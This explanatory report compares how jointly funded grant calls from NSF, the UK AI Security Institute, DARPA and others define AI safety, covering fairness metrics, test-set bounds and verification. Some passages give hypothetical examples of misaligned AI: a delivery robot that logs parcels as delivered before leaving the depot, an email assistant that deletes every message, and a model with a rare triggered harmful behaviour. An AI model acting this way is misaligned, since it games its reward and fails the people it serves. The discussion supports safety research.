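# How jointly funded grant calls define AI safety

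## What a jointly funded call is and how it defines safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Universities and institutes do much of this work with grant money. A competitive grant starts with a call for proposals, a public document in which a funder invites researchers to apply and sets out what the money is for, who may apply and how reviewers will judge the applications. American agencies call it a solicitation. In a jointly funded call, two or more bodies, such as a government agency and a company, support one pool of projects through a single document.

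Since 2019, several jointly funded calls have offered money for research on safe, trustworthy or reliable AI, but they have focused on different failures. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, worked with Amazon to fund research on software that treats some groups of people worse than others. In 2023, it worked with two philanthropies to fund research on machine-learning systems that fail in conditions they weren't tested in. The UK government and its partners want ways to stop powerful future systems from acting against human intentions. Funders have to choose a working definition of safety for each call so that applicants can tell whether their research qualifies.

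Most calls follow much the same procedure. The funder publishes the call, applicants submit proposals by a deadline, reviewers score them and the funder chooses which to support. At NSF, usually three to ten outside experts read each proposal before a programme officer recommends whether to fund it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, added a step to its own call. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then developed a full application with help from an expert the institute assigned.

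### Who pays, and why they pay together

A co-funder is any organization that contributes resources to a call run by another organization. It may be another agency of the same government, a company, a philanthropy or a second country's government. The cover page of NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) lists two other government agencies (the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology), two companies (Capital One and Intel) and a philanthropy (the Simons Foundation). The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* (2025) has a foreign government body, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, among its backers. Contributions don't have to be grant money. Amazon Web Services supplied computing power to the Alignment Project, and private investors offered venture capital.

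The most common reason for contributing public or charitable money to a joint call is that companies will not do the research on their own. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets the scope of a programme run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes national security problems that industry neglects because they bring no immediate commercial payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a call about the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, makes a similar argument and requires applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem.

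Funders also give companies reasons to join. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* says that technology companies can apply results quickly if researchers frame their questions around real data and systems. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page says that participating companies gain credibility in national security and help shape how the next generation of systems is verified. Both sources are meant to attract partners, so they are weak evidence of why any particular company joined.

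The problem for philanthropies is reaching researchers. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $5 million to NSF for the agency to distribute, probably because of NSF's review system and its standing with university scientists. Partners can evidently fund the same call for different reasons. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF's list of application areas included medicine, criminal justice and finance.

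Pooling money also lets a call fund a wider range of recipients. In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, non-profits typically receive grants, while companies may receive an investment in exchange for equity. Co-funders' control over selection varies between calls. NSF kept Amazon out of the selection of proposals, whereas the UK institute let each funder score applications by its own criteria.

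### The parts of a call that do the defining

Readers usually have to piece together a call's definition of safety from several parts of the text, because funders seldom state it in one sentence. Some of these parts are much more binding on applicants than others.

A call names its subject in the title and states the problem in its opening paragraphs. The title of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) refers to systems with components trained on data, such as a car with a learned vision module. Its stated problem is that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives limited assurance about conditions the system has never encountered. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners instead start from the claim that making each model safe is insufficient once agents with different owners interact.

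The list of topics that comes next is usually the loosest part of the call, even though it looks like the definition. NSF, in its 2021 call with Amazon, listed transparency, accountability, bias and many other topics, and said that the topics of interest were not limited to these. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* encourages researchers who are uncertain about the scope to apply anyway. Such lists show what the funder expects to receive, but are a poor guide to what it would refuse.

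Exclusions set firmer limits by stating that a kind of research is out of scope, and NSF wrote four of them into the 2023 call. Rules on who can apply can have a similar effect without mentioning any topic. The lead investigator on a 2021 fairness project had to have expertise in computer science, which steered the programme towards computational answers to a problem that sociologists and lawyers also study. Companies could apply to the Alignment Project, but they cannot lead a project under the multi-agent call.

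Some funders also require every proposal to contain certain sections. In 2023 NSF required four, titled Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, and returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Reviewers then assess proposals against special criteria. NSF judges proposals in every science on intellectual merit and broader impacts, neither of which addresses AI safety. It sets out its view of safety in the special criteria it adds for a single programme, which in 2023 repeated the four required sections almost word for word.

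A call's exclusions and required sections are more informative than its label. Suppose a hospital team has a method that makes a tumour detector more accurate. The work fits the title *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, since missing fewer tumours makes patients safer, but NSF excluded proposals that increase safety mainly as a side effect of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. A second team that wants to protect the same detector from hackers would also be ineligible, because NSF excluded research on securing these systems against adversaries. DARPA, however, made resistance to adversaries one of the three main headings of AI Forge.

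Similarly, the Safety Plan required applicants to state the conditions under which their system would be safe and to supply a technique for checking how safe it was. This section is hard to write without some thought about where the system will operate and how it might fail there.

The label "trustworthy AI" covers very different research. NSF and Amazon described the goal of their fairness programme as trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that co-funds the multi-agent call, places that call partly under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. A researcher who studies bias in face recognition and one who studies collusion between trading agents could both use the label for their work, so neither could use it to decide which call to apply to.

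Exclusions also need careful interpretation, because a funder may exclude a topic simply to keep its programmes from overlapping. In the fairness call, for instance, NSF directed proposals centred on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting personal data, to its cybersecurity programme. This is little evidence of whether NSF thought privacy mattered to trustworthy AI. NSF may have excluded adversaries in 2023 for a similar reason, although it didn't give one.

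### Three questions to put to every call

Because the parts differ so much from one call to the next, it helps to read all of them with the same questions in hand:

1. Which failure is the research supposed to prevent?
2. In which systems?
3. What evidence would count as success?

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* answers all three questions clearly. The failures include crashes, wrong predictions, and less obvious problems, such as a system reporting high confidence in unfamiliar conditions or competently pursuing an objective nobody intended. The systems are those with trained components in high-stakes settings, and general models that developers may later build into many products. The evidence is a precise safety specification, backed by analysis that rests on mathematical proof or rigorous experiment.

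Other calls leave one of the answers open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* specifies the failure: AI systems carrying out, or attempting to carry out, actions that endanger collective security. The institute was much less specific about evidence. It told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and its five assessment criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team) would suit research on almost any subject. This may be because it is easier to specify what would prove a braking system safe than what would prove the same of a model more powerful than any that exists.

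### Fairness, assurance and alignment

The answers to the first and third questions use a small set of terms, three of which need plain definitions at the start.

A system is fair if it does not treat people or groups differently without justification. CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021) includes an example of unfairness from Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon University: an advertising system that shows better-paid jobs only to men.

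Assurance is evidence, from proof or systematic testing, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. For example, a carmaker that wants to sell a self-braking car needs assurance that the car will stop for a pedestrian in rain at dusk. A good record on dry, sunny roads does not provide it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If someone asks an email assistant to get their unread messages down to zero and it deletes them all, it has followed the instruction but is misaligned with what the person wanted.

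A system can have one of the three without the others. The car might brake reliably but still detect dark-skinned pedestrians later than light-skinned ones if the requirement didn't include equal detection. Assurance also differs in kind from the other two because it concerns the strength of the evidence, whatever that evidence is about. One could in principle seek assurance of fairness or of alignment.

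### The calls compared

Most of the material for a comparison comes from five calls or series of calls. For AI Forge, the relevant text is DARPA's public report. The solicitation itself goes to members of a research forum that universities ask to join, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the site that handles the programme's applications.

The sums below measure different things. NSF's are the amounts it expected to spend, and NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that its list of awards leaves out Amazon's share of each project. The Alignment Project grew after its launch, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. DARPA gave a range per project for AI Forge. The figure for the multi-agent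 call, from Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), is a maximum.

| Call | Year | Partners | Money | Safety in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | 2019 to 2021 | NSF, Amazon | $7.6 million expected in the 2019 call, and again in 2021 | AI systems treat people and groups without unjustified differences, so that all of society can accept and use them |
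| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20 million expected over two years | Systems with trained components meet a precise safety requirement in unfamiliar conditions, with rigorous evidence |
| The Alignment Project | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and others; later OpenAI and Microsoft | £15 million at launch, later £27 million | Advanced AI acts as people intend and stays under human control |
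| AI Forge | 2026 | DARPA, NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with AI companies in the forum | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | AI in national security use is reliable, understandable to its operators and secure against adversaries |
| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Google.org | Up to $10 million | Networks of AI agents with different owners do not produce harms that checks on single agents would miss |

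Five cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish one, and these five are not independent. NSF took part in three of them, and Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Amazon (counting its cloud computing arm) each backed two. The possible causes of a change in wording also changed over the same period. NSF's partner was Amazon in 2019, Open Philanthropy in 2023 and DARPA in 2026, and over those years the White House changed hands twice and AI systems became far more capable. If the meaning of safety differs between those calls, the partner, the government or the date could explain it, and no two calls in the table differ in only one of these.

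## Safety as fairness and trustworthiness

The earliest calls in the comparison belong to the Fairness in Artificial Intelligence programme, which NSF and Amazon opened in 2019 and repeated in 2020 and 2021. These calls address systems that work well for most people but treat some groups worse.

### The case for fairness

In the 2021 call, NSF reasoned that society has to accept AI before anyone can use it on a large scale, that acceptance depends on trustworthiness, and that trustworthiness depends on being able to assess and demonstrate that systems are fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. The word "demonstrate" makes this standard demanding, because a developer who has built a fair system but cannot show that it is fair has not met it.

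The argument is most persuasive for harms that ordinary testing misses. Suppose a benefits office takes claims by phone, and its speech recognition software transcribes 95% of calls correctly. If nine in ten callers have an accent that was common in the training data, the software might transcribe 97% of their calls correctly but only 77% of everyone else's. The office would then delay or refuse claims from people who had done nothing wrong, even though its overall accuracy looked good. Systems already in use can cause this harm without any component breaking.

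When the first grants went out, NSF wrote that the ability to build learning systems had grown explosively, but the ability to check whether they were fair was still at an early stage. Researchers had not fully worked out what bias is or how it gets into AI. Companies therefore had no established test to apply, which is a good reason to fund basic research.

NSF and Amazon did not describe their fairness programme as AI safety. In the 2021 call, the word "safety" appears only in a list of benefits that AI could bring, alongside economic growth and health. The programme still belongs in the comparison because NSF had to answer the same three questions as the funders of later safety calls. In a 2024 call on responsible technology, NSF listed both safety and fairness among the values that could guide developers, and pointed applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as a related programme.

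### What NSF asked for in 2021

NSF listed six broad topics:

- designing fairness into AI systems
- transparency, explainability, inclusivity and accountability
- factors that affect whether an algorithm is trustworthy
- systems that make or support ethical decisions
- detecting, reducing or preventing bias in data and algorithms
- keeping systems impartial and inclusive

The examples of technical contributions include statistical methods for detecting bias while a system is running, interfaces that make results easier to interpret, and studies of how design choices affect fairness in speech, vision and language software. Another example is an algorithm that adjusts when the people it serves differ from those in its training data. This is a robustness problem, but NSF was interested in it here only where the difference lies between subgroups of the population.

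Every proposal needed three labelled sections, and NSF returned any that lacked one without review. Under "Transformative research", applicants explained their questions and why these mattered to fairness. Under "Embedding innovation in real systems", they described how they would develop or test the work in practice. Even purely theoretical proposals needed this section. Under "Evaluation", applicants named the metrics they would use. Projects also had to be driven by fairness and show computational innovation. A faster speech recognizer would fail the first condition, and a legal study of how courts treat algorithmic evidence would probably fail the second.

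NSF let applicants choose the metric and set no minimum level of fairness for systems. This is looser than the Safety Plan it required in 2023.

The agency expected its $7.6 million to cover 10 to 12 projects of up to three years each. NSF and Amazon originally planned to commit up to $10 million each over three years, according to *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, a news item from the engineering society ASME.

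### How the text changed after 2019

The central argument about acceptance and trustworthiness is almost the same in the 2019 and 2021 calls. So are the expected budget and the instruction to take proposals centred on differential privacy to the cybersecurity programme. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities to demonstrate | Fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability | The same four, with impartiality and inclusivity added in the summary; fairness now includes broad accessibility and utility |
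| Disciplines named | Computer science, information science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, cognitive science, psychology | The same seven, plus sociology, decision science and economics |
| Computer science expertise of the lead investigator | Expected | Required |
| Projects | 6 to 9, at $750,000 to $1.25 million each | 10 to 12, at $600,000 to $1 million each |
| Choice of fairness metric | Not discussed | A decision that needs people from outside technology |

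The topic list also grew, apparently in two steps. *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI* (Wright, 2020) quotes a list that differs from both the 2019 and 2021 versions and probably comes from the 2020 call. It adds algorithmic advances, fairness objectives, and accessibility and utility to the 2019 topics, but leaves out inclusivity. By 2021, the list included inclusivity again, and participatory design (involving the people who will use a system in designing it) and an explicit mention of social biases had been added.

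NSF came to describe fairness as a more social problem while tightening its rule on who could lead the research. In 2019, it said that it expected the lead investigator to have expertise in computer science, but its formal eligibility rules did not restrict who could serve. In 2021, it made that expertise a formal eligibility requirement. NSF gave no reason for the change, but it may have wanted to keep a widening subject within the computing research that the programme existed to fund.

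### When fairness criteria conflict

Both versions invite researchers to prove that certain fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent. One proof of this kind needs only arithmetic.

Suppose a lender uses a program to predict which applicants will default, and refuses everyone the program flags. Three measures describe its performance:

- **Precision (PPV):** the share of flagged applicants who really would default.
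- **Detection rate (TPR):** the share of would-be defaulters whom the program flags.
- **False positive rate:** the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom the program flags anyway.

Fairness could mean that precision is the same for every group, or that the false positive rate is. Equal precision makes a flag equally reliable for every group. If false positive rates are equal, creditworthy people in every group run the same risk of being wrongly refused. Both criteria sound reasonable, and a lender might hope to satisfy both.

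Now take a group in which a share *p* of the applicants would default. The program correctly flags a share of the whole group equal to *p* × TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of applicants who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

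If precision and detection are the same in two groups, the second and third terms are the same too. The first term depends on *p*, so groups with different default rates must have different false positive rates, unless the program never flags a creditworthy applicant or never catches a defaulter.

The gap can be large. Here are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with precision and detection both at 80%:

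| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A creditworthy applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups.

The lender can close the gap only by giving up something else. If it raised the false positive rate in group B to 20% without changing the detection rate, it would wrongly refuse 160 people there instead of 40, and half of its flags in that group would be wrong. If it lowered the false positive rate in group A to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, it would catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters. Better software could reduce errors in both groups, but a difference would remain as long as the program made any errors.

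Statistical parity, a criterion NSF mentions in the 2021 call, requires the program to flag the same share of each group. It flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. If it flagged half of group B too, it would refuse 500 people in that group. Only 200 people in the group are defaulters, so at least 300 of the refusals would be wrong.

The mathematics shows which criteria the lender cannot satisfy together, but not which one it should give up. The lender cares most about precision and detection, because these determine its losses. A creditworthy person in group A has more reason to care about false positives. Someone also has to decide whether to take the default rates at face value. Group A might default more often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest.

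NSF acknowledged in 2021 that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that choosing one is more than a technical matter. It said the choice should draw on policy makers, resource managers, business leaders, product developers, the justice system and government representatives. NSF described these groups as taking part in implementing and evaluating systems, and did not list borrowers among them.

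### Responsible technology and its philanthropic partners

NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2024), known as ReDDDoT, opened in January 2024 and gave affected people a larger role. It had five philanthropic partners: the Ford Foundation, Siegel Family Endowment, Pivotal Ventures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. They contributed money to NSF each year and did not review proposals, although NSF could share proposal information and anonymous reviews with them.

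The programme aimed to build ethical, legal and social considerations, and community values, into technology at every stage from first idea to use. Its three priority areas were AI, biotechnology, and the prevention or mitigation of disasters. NSF expected to spend $16 million on workshops, planning grants, research networks and full projects, the largest of which could receive $1.5 million over three years. NSF later announced that the first round had awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams.

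NSF gave eleven examples of values, including safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and security, but did not define any of them. It suggested that a project might study how people can jointly define principles such as safety and fairness in a given field and put them into practice. In the Fairness in AI programme, NSF had at least chosen the harm, whereas here it offered to fund projects that would make that choice. For example, a hospital and its patients might decide that a safe triage system is one that never overrules a nurse, while another hospital might care more about waiting times, and both projects could qualify.

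The eligibility rules were also wider. Companies, community organizations, and state, local and tribal governments could apply, and project leaders needed experience with responsible technology rather than computer science. NSF wanted the people most affected by a technology to be able to shape its development, and told reviewers to consider whether a team had suitable plans for involving them. Under these rules, an association of borrowers with relevant expertise could have led a study of which fairness criterion lenders should use.

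The partners' reasons concerned justice and had little to do with acceptance. In NSF's launch announcement, the Ford Foundation's president, Darren Walker, warned that unaccountable technology endangers social justice. The McGovern Foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, wanted technologies that advance equity, sustainability and justice.

NSF revised the text for a second round in April 2025, three months after a change of administration. HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, a commercial listing of the new call, put the expected funding at $12 million. NSF replaced the goal of empowering communities, including "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", with one of empowering "all Americans", and removed the word "inclusive" from its goal of creating broad communities of interest. The main aims and the three technology areas stayed the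 same.

### Whom acceptance serves

The Fairness in AI calls include acceptance as a goal, which raises the question of whose interests the research serves. Companies and agencies that adopt AI want people to accept it, but the people it makes decisions about want good decisions and may have sound reasons to reject a system.

Parts of the text favour adopters of AI. NSF wanted systems that would be "readily accepted and deployed", and said that the projects would help the United States capitalize on AI. It also presented the partnership as useful to companies, many of which had recognized that AI had to be trustworthy to be effective. AIwire (2019) reported that sceptics were already worried about the influence of Amazon and other large companies over fairness guidelines.

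Acceptance is a poor guide to fairness. Women who never see an advertisement for a well-paid job have nothing to object to, so an advertising system could be both widely accepted and unfair. Loan applicants and defendants don't choose the software that lenders and courts use. A lender could also make its refusals more acceptable by explaining them more politely, without changing any decisions. Research on better explanations could help lenders do this as easily as it could help applicants challenge mistakes. The call doesn't exclude a finding that nobody should use a certain kind of system, but such a finding would fit awkwardly into a programme meant to broaden acceptance.

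The best reply to the concern that the call encouraged work on winning acceptance for unfair systems comes from the parts that bound applicants. NSF asked reviewers how well a project would contribute to fairness, work in real systems and evaluate its results. None of these three special criteria mentions acceptance, so a proposal to make people more comfortable with an unfair system would have had little to recommend it. NSF also wanted acceptance across groups that differ in age, gender, health, income and education, so approval from a majority would not be enough. Researchers had to publish their results and release their code under an open licence. A campaign group could therefore examine Amazon's products with a bias-detection method that Amazon had helped to fund.

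This reply is convincing for research that measures or reduces bias, where the adopters and the people affected can use the same tools. It is less convincing for the choice between criteria, because whichever one the lender gives up, some people will be worse off. NSF's list of people to consult omits them, and participatory design, which might have included them, was an optional topic.

ReDDDoT addresses that omission, but its evidence requirements are weaker. Its special criteria cover the need for the work, plans to share the results, and the team's make-up. A project could meet all of them without measuring whether any system treated people better afterwards. Applicants to the fairness programme, by contrast, had to name their metrics before NSF would review the proposal.

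## Safety as robustness and assurance

In 2023, NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant call with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. The call asked for much stronger evidence of safety. Under its definition, a system is safe if there is high confidence that it meets a stated requirement, given certain assumptions about its environment.

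The requirement has to be end-to-end, meaning that it covers the behaviour of the whole system. A car's vision module might detect 99.9% of pedestrians, but whether the car stops in time also depends on the brakes, the road surface and the software that decides when to brake.

NSF gave five examples of what safety could mean: robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to tail risks (rare events with severe consequences), safe generalization to unfamiliar domains, and reliability when people make mistakes. All five address the risk that a system that worked well in development will face different conditions in use.

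The agency said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. A car that never hit anyone would not meet this standard if its makers couldn't explain why.

### What every proposal had to do

NSF set six requirements, which applicants had to address under four headings. The right-hand column of this table shows how a team working on a self-braking car might have addressed them.

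| Requirement | Heading | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the learned components and explain why they suit the system | Components | A neural network finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can write rules for every way a person can look |
| State in plain English what end-to-end safety means, either mathematically or empirically | Rationale | The car stops at least a metre short of a pedestrian in all but 1 in 100,000 encounters |
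| Justify why this property is critical | Rationale | A failure could kill someone |
| Identify the assumptions about the environment | Safety Plan | The car is travelling at 50 km/h or less, with working headlights and no ice on the road |
| Provide a technique for establishing how far the system has the property | Safety Plan | A simulator searches for combinations of weather, light and clothing in which the car stops late |
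| Validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with a real system | Validation | The team repeats the worst simulated cases on a test track, using a small-scale car and dummies |

The last requirement applies to the technique as well as the car. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop late in one wet run out of 500, the team has to find out whether a real car does the same.

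Applicants could most easily have abused the assumptions about the environment. A team could promise almost perfect safety by assuming dry roads, daylight and a speed of 10 km/h. NSF tried to prevent this by asking for realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" test environments, and for methods that would work beyond a single problem. Reviewers still had to judge how much pessimism was appropriate. Even narrow assumptions have some value if developers state them, because operators then know when the guarantee no longer applies.

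NSF offered Foundation awards of up to $800,000 over three years and Synergy awards of $800,001 to $1.5 million over four years. It planned to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each of two deadlines. If all nine were funded at the maximum, each deadline's awards would total $10 million, half of the planned $20 million. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return a proposal without review if its validation plan left out these experiments.

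### Why a fixed test set assures little

NSF objected that fixed test sets reveal little about how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Even in familiar conditions, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

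(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI safety tests and credited the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

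The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. The table is based on a hypothetical fleet of cars that meets a million pedestrians a day.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
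|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer with 3,000 clean runs can therefore claim only that the car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to establish that.

The claim also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in rain at dusk, and the car fails in 10% of these but never at any other time. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, five times the bound its makers calculated from 3,000 failure-free runs on dry, sunny roads. If the test had matched real driving, about 150 of the runs would have been in rain at dusk, and the car would almost certainly have failed some of them. Even if it had passed all 150, the bound for rain at dusk would be 3/150, or 1 in 50.

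The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer carried out the 3,000 runs at only 30 crossings, and failures depend mainly on the layout of the crossing, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound would be about 1 in 10.

A system that keeps learning after release raises another problem, because its tests were run on an earlier version. Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, told Federal News Network that the programme was looking for ways to keep software safe as it adapts to new data.

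Fixed test sets are still useful despite these limits. Kaur calculated that a model that causes harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts without causing harm. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520. However, a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that does so once in 2,000, so a clean result gives a developer very little help in telling the two apart. NSF's objection is strongest for rare failures, which are the ones that matter most in a car or an aircraft.

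### Proof, simulation and monitoring

Mathematical proof can avoid the sampling problem. A verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and tries to prove that the property always holds. If it doesn't, the program may find a case where it fails.

Researchers have used formal verification on ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. The inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so researchers can write down exactly what the networks should do. It is much harder to prove that a car stops for every pedestrian, because nobody has a formula that separates images of pedestrians from all other images. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which to prove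 strong guarantees about the real world.

NSF had largely anticipated this criticism. It acknowledged that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible, and accepted empirical evidence as well as proof. Its main alternative was to generate test data systematically from difficult but realistic conditions. If the car's developer did all 3,000 runs in rain at dusk without a failure, the bound for those conditions would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000.

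This helps only with dangers someone has thought of. For "unknown unknowns", NSF wanted better ways to monitor systems for unexpected hazards and odd behaviour, including after release.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) has since made part of this problem measurable. It builds on a method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. Similarly, if 1,000 runs of a coding agent have produced 12 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance of a new kind on the next run is about 1.2%.

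A developer who checks this estimate after every run, and stops testing once it looks low enough, may be stopping during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues derived an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the simpler bounds they compared it with. The bound measures how often new failures would occur, but not how bad they would be. A fatal failure that happens once in a million runs would hardly affect it, so developers would still need the monitoring NSF asked for.

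### What NSF excluded, and why

Two of the four exclusions kept out ordinary machine learning. NSF would not fund proposals that applied existing methods without considering characteristics such as robustness, uncertainty and changing conditions, or proposals about learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety. A hospital team that wanted to train a standard network to predict sepsis would have been ineligible, even if the network could save many lives. NSF wanted general principles of safe design. Without these rules, applicants could have relabelled almost any medical or robotics project as safety research.

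Safety as a by-product of better performance is excluded because fixed test sets are a weak measure of safety. A tumour detector's accuracy might rise from 95% to 97% because it reads routine scans better, yet it could remain just as unreliable on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Developers also have plenty of reasons to improve accuracy without a safety grant.

*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong announcing the call, interpreted this rule as excluding research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning research that also makes AI systems much more powerful. A commenter replied that the wording was narrower and might still allow work that improved a model's situational awareness (its understanding of its own circumstances).

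The commenter's reading is closer to the text. NSF excluded proposals based on how they would achieve safety, regardless of their side effects. A method that helped robots recover in unfamiliar surroundings could make them far more capable and still qualify.

NSF probably excluded defence against adversaries to avoid paying for the same work twice. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, a slightly later call for NSF's cybersecurity programme, included adversarial threats to machine learning among its topics of interest. NSF expected to spend $69 million a year on that programme, almost seven times the annual budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

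A technical argument also supports separating the two subjects. The 3/*n* bound assumes that dangerous conditions turn up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them. A car might misread a stop sign only when a sticker covers one corner. This would almost never happen by accident, so thousands of runs without a failure would be good evidence that the car is safe in ordinary driving but almost no evidence that it would withstand sabotage.

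### How much room the text left for alignment

The call also covers failures that don't depend on unfamiliar conditions. NSF included "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the silent failures that developers must prevent, and repeated the phrase in a notice for a webinar about the call (NSF, 2023). The phrase is close to a definition of misalignment. Suppose a company rewards a delivery robot for each parcel it records as delivered, and the robot learns to record them before it leaves the depot. It would do this as reliably in snow as in sunshine, so a test of robustness to weather would not reveal the problem.

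NSF also said that safety might sometimes require researchers to inspect and interpret a model's internal logic to find behaviour that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, would miss. If one input in a million triggers a harmful behaviour, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 random tests is about 0.3%. Researchers who could read the model's internal workings might find the behaviour without testing an input that triggers it.

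The LessWrong announcement, also posted on the Alignment Forum as *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, cited the passage on internal logic and NSF's request for better monitoring as evidence that transparency and anomaly detection were in scope. Both were, but alignment researchers still had to fit their work into the four required sections, none of which mentions unintended objectives or internal logic. They had to define safe behaviour and provide a way to measure it. This would be easy enough for the delivery robot, since the team could compare its records with customers' receipts. It would be much harder for a general assistant, because nobody can write a complete account of what its users want, and much alignment research exists because of that difficulty.

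Talks at a February 2025 meeting suggest that the programme left little room for alignment research. The event's web page, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by investigators in the programme. Most of the titles concern the control, verification or testing of autonomous systems. Only a few come close to alignment, including Sandhya Saisubramanian's talk on aligning the norms of agents and people and Daniel Brown's on learning rewards safely. Titles are weak evidence of what a project involves, and the pattern may reflect who applied as much as how NSF chose.

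### The specification objection

The main objection to this view of safety is that a general chatbot has no agreed specification to verify. People can agree that a car should stop for pedestrians, but they are less likely to agree on whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, since the same answer could help a locked-out tenant or a burglar. A requirement that refers only to the chatbot's words can't distinguish between these cases.

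The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the same difficulty. Its *FRG Call for research ideas* sought work on the gap between assuring small, specialized systems and assuring general-purpose ones.

People who agree on a requirement in ordinary language may still formalize it badly. *claimcheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for catching such mistakes, gives the example of a specification for a sorting program that requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the original items. A verifier would prove a program correct even if it always returned an empty list. A programmer would soon notice the missing requirement, but gaps in a formal version of "do not harm the user" could be much harder to find. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no system that could turn ambiguous requirements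 into correct and complete specifications across open-ended tasks.

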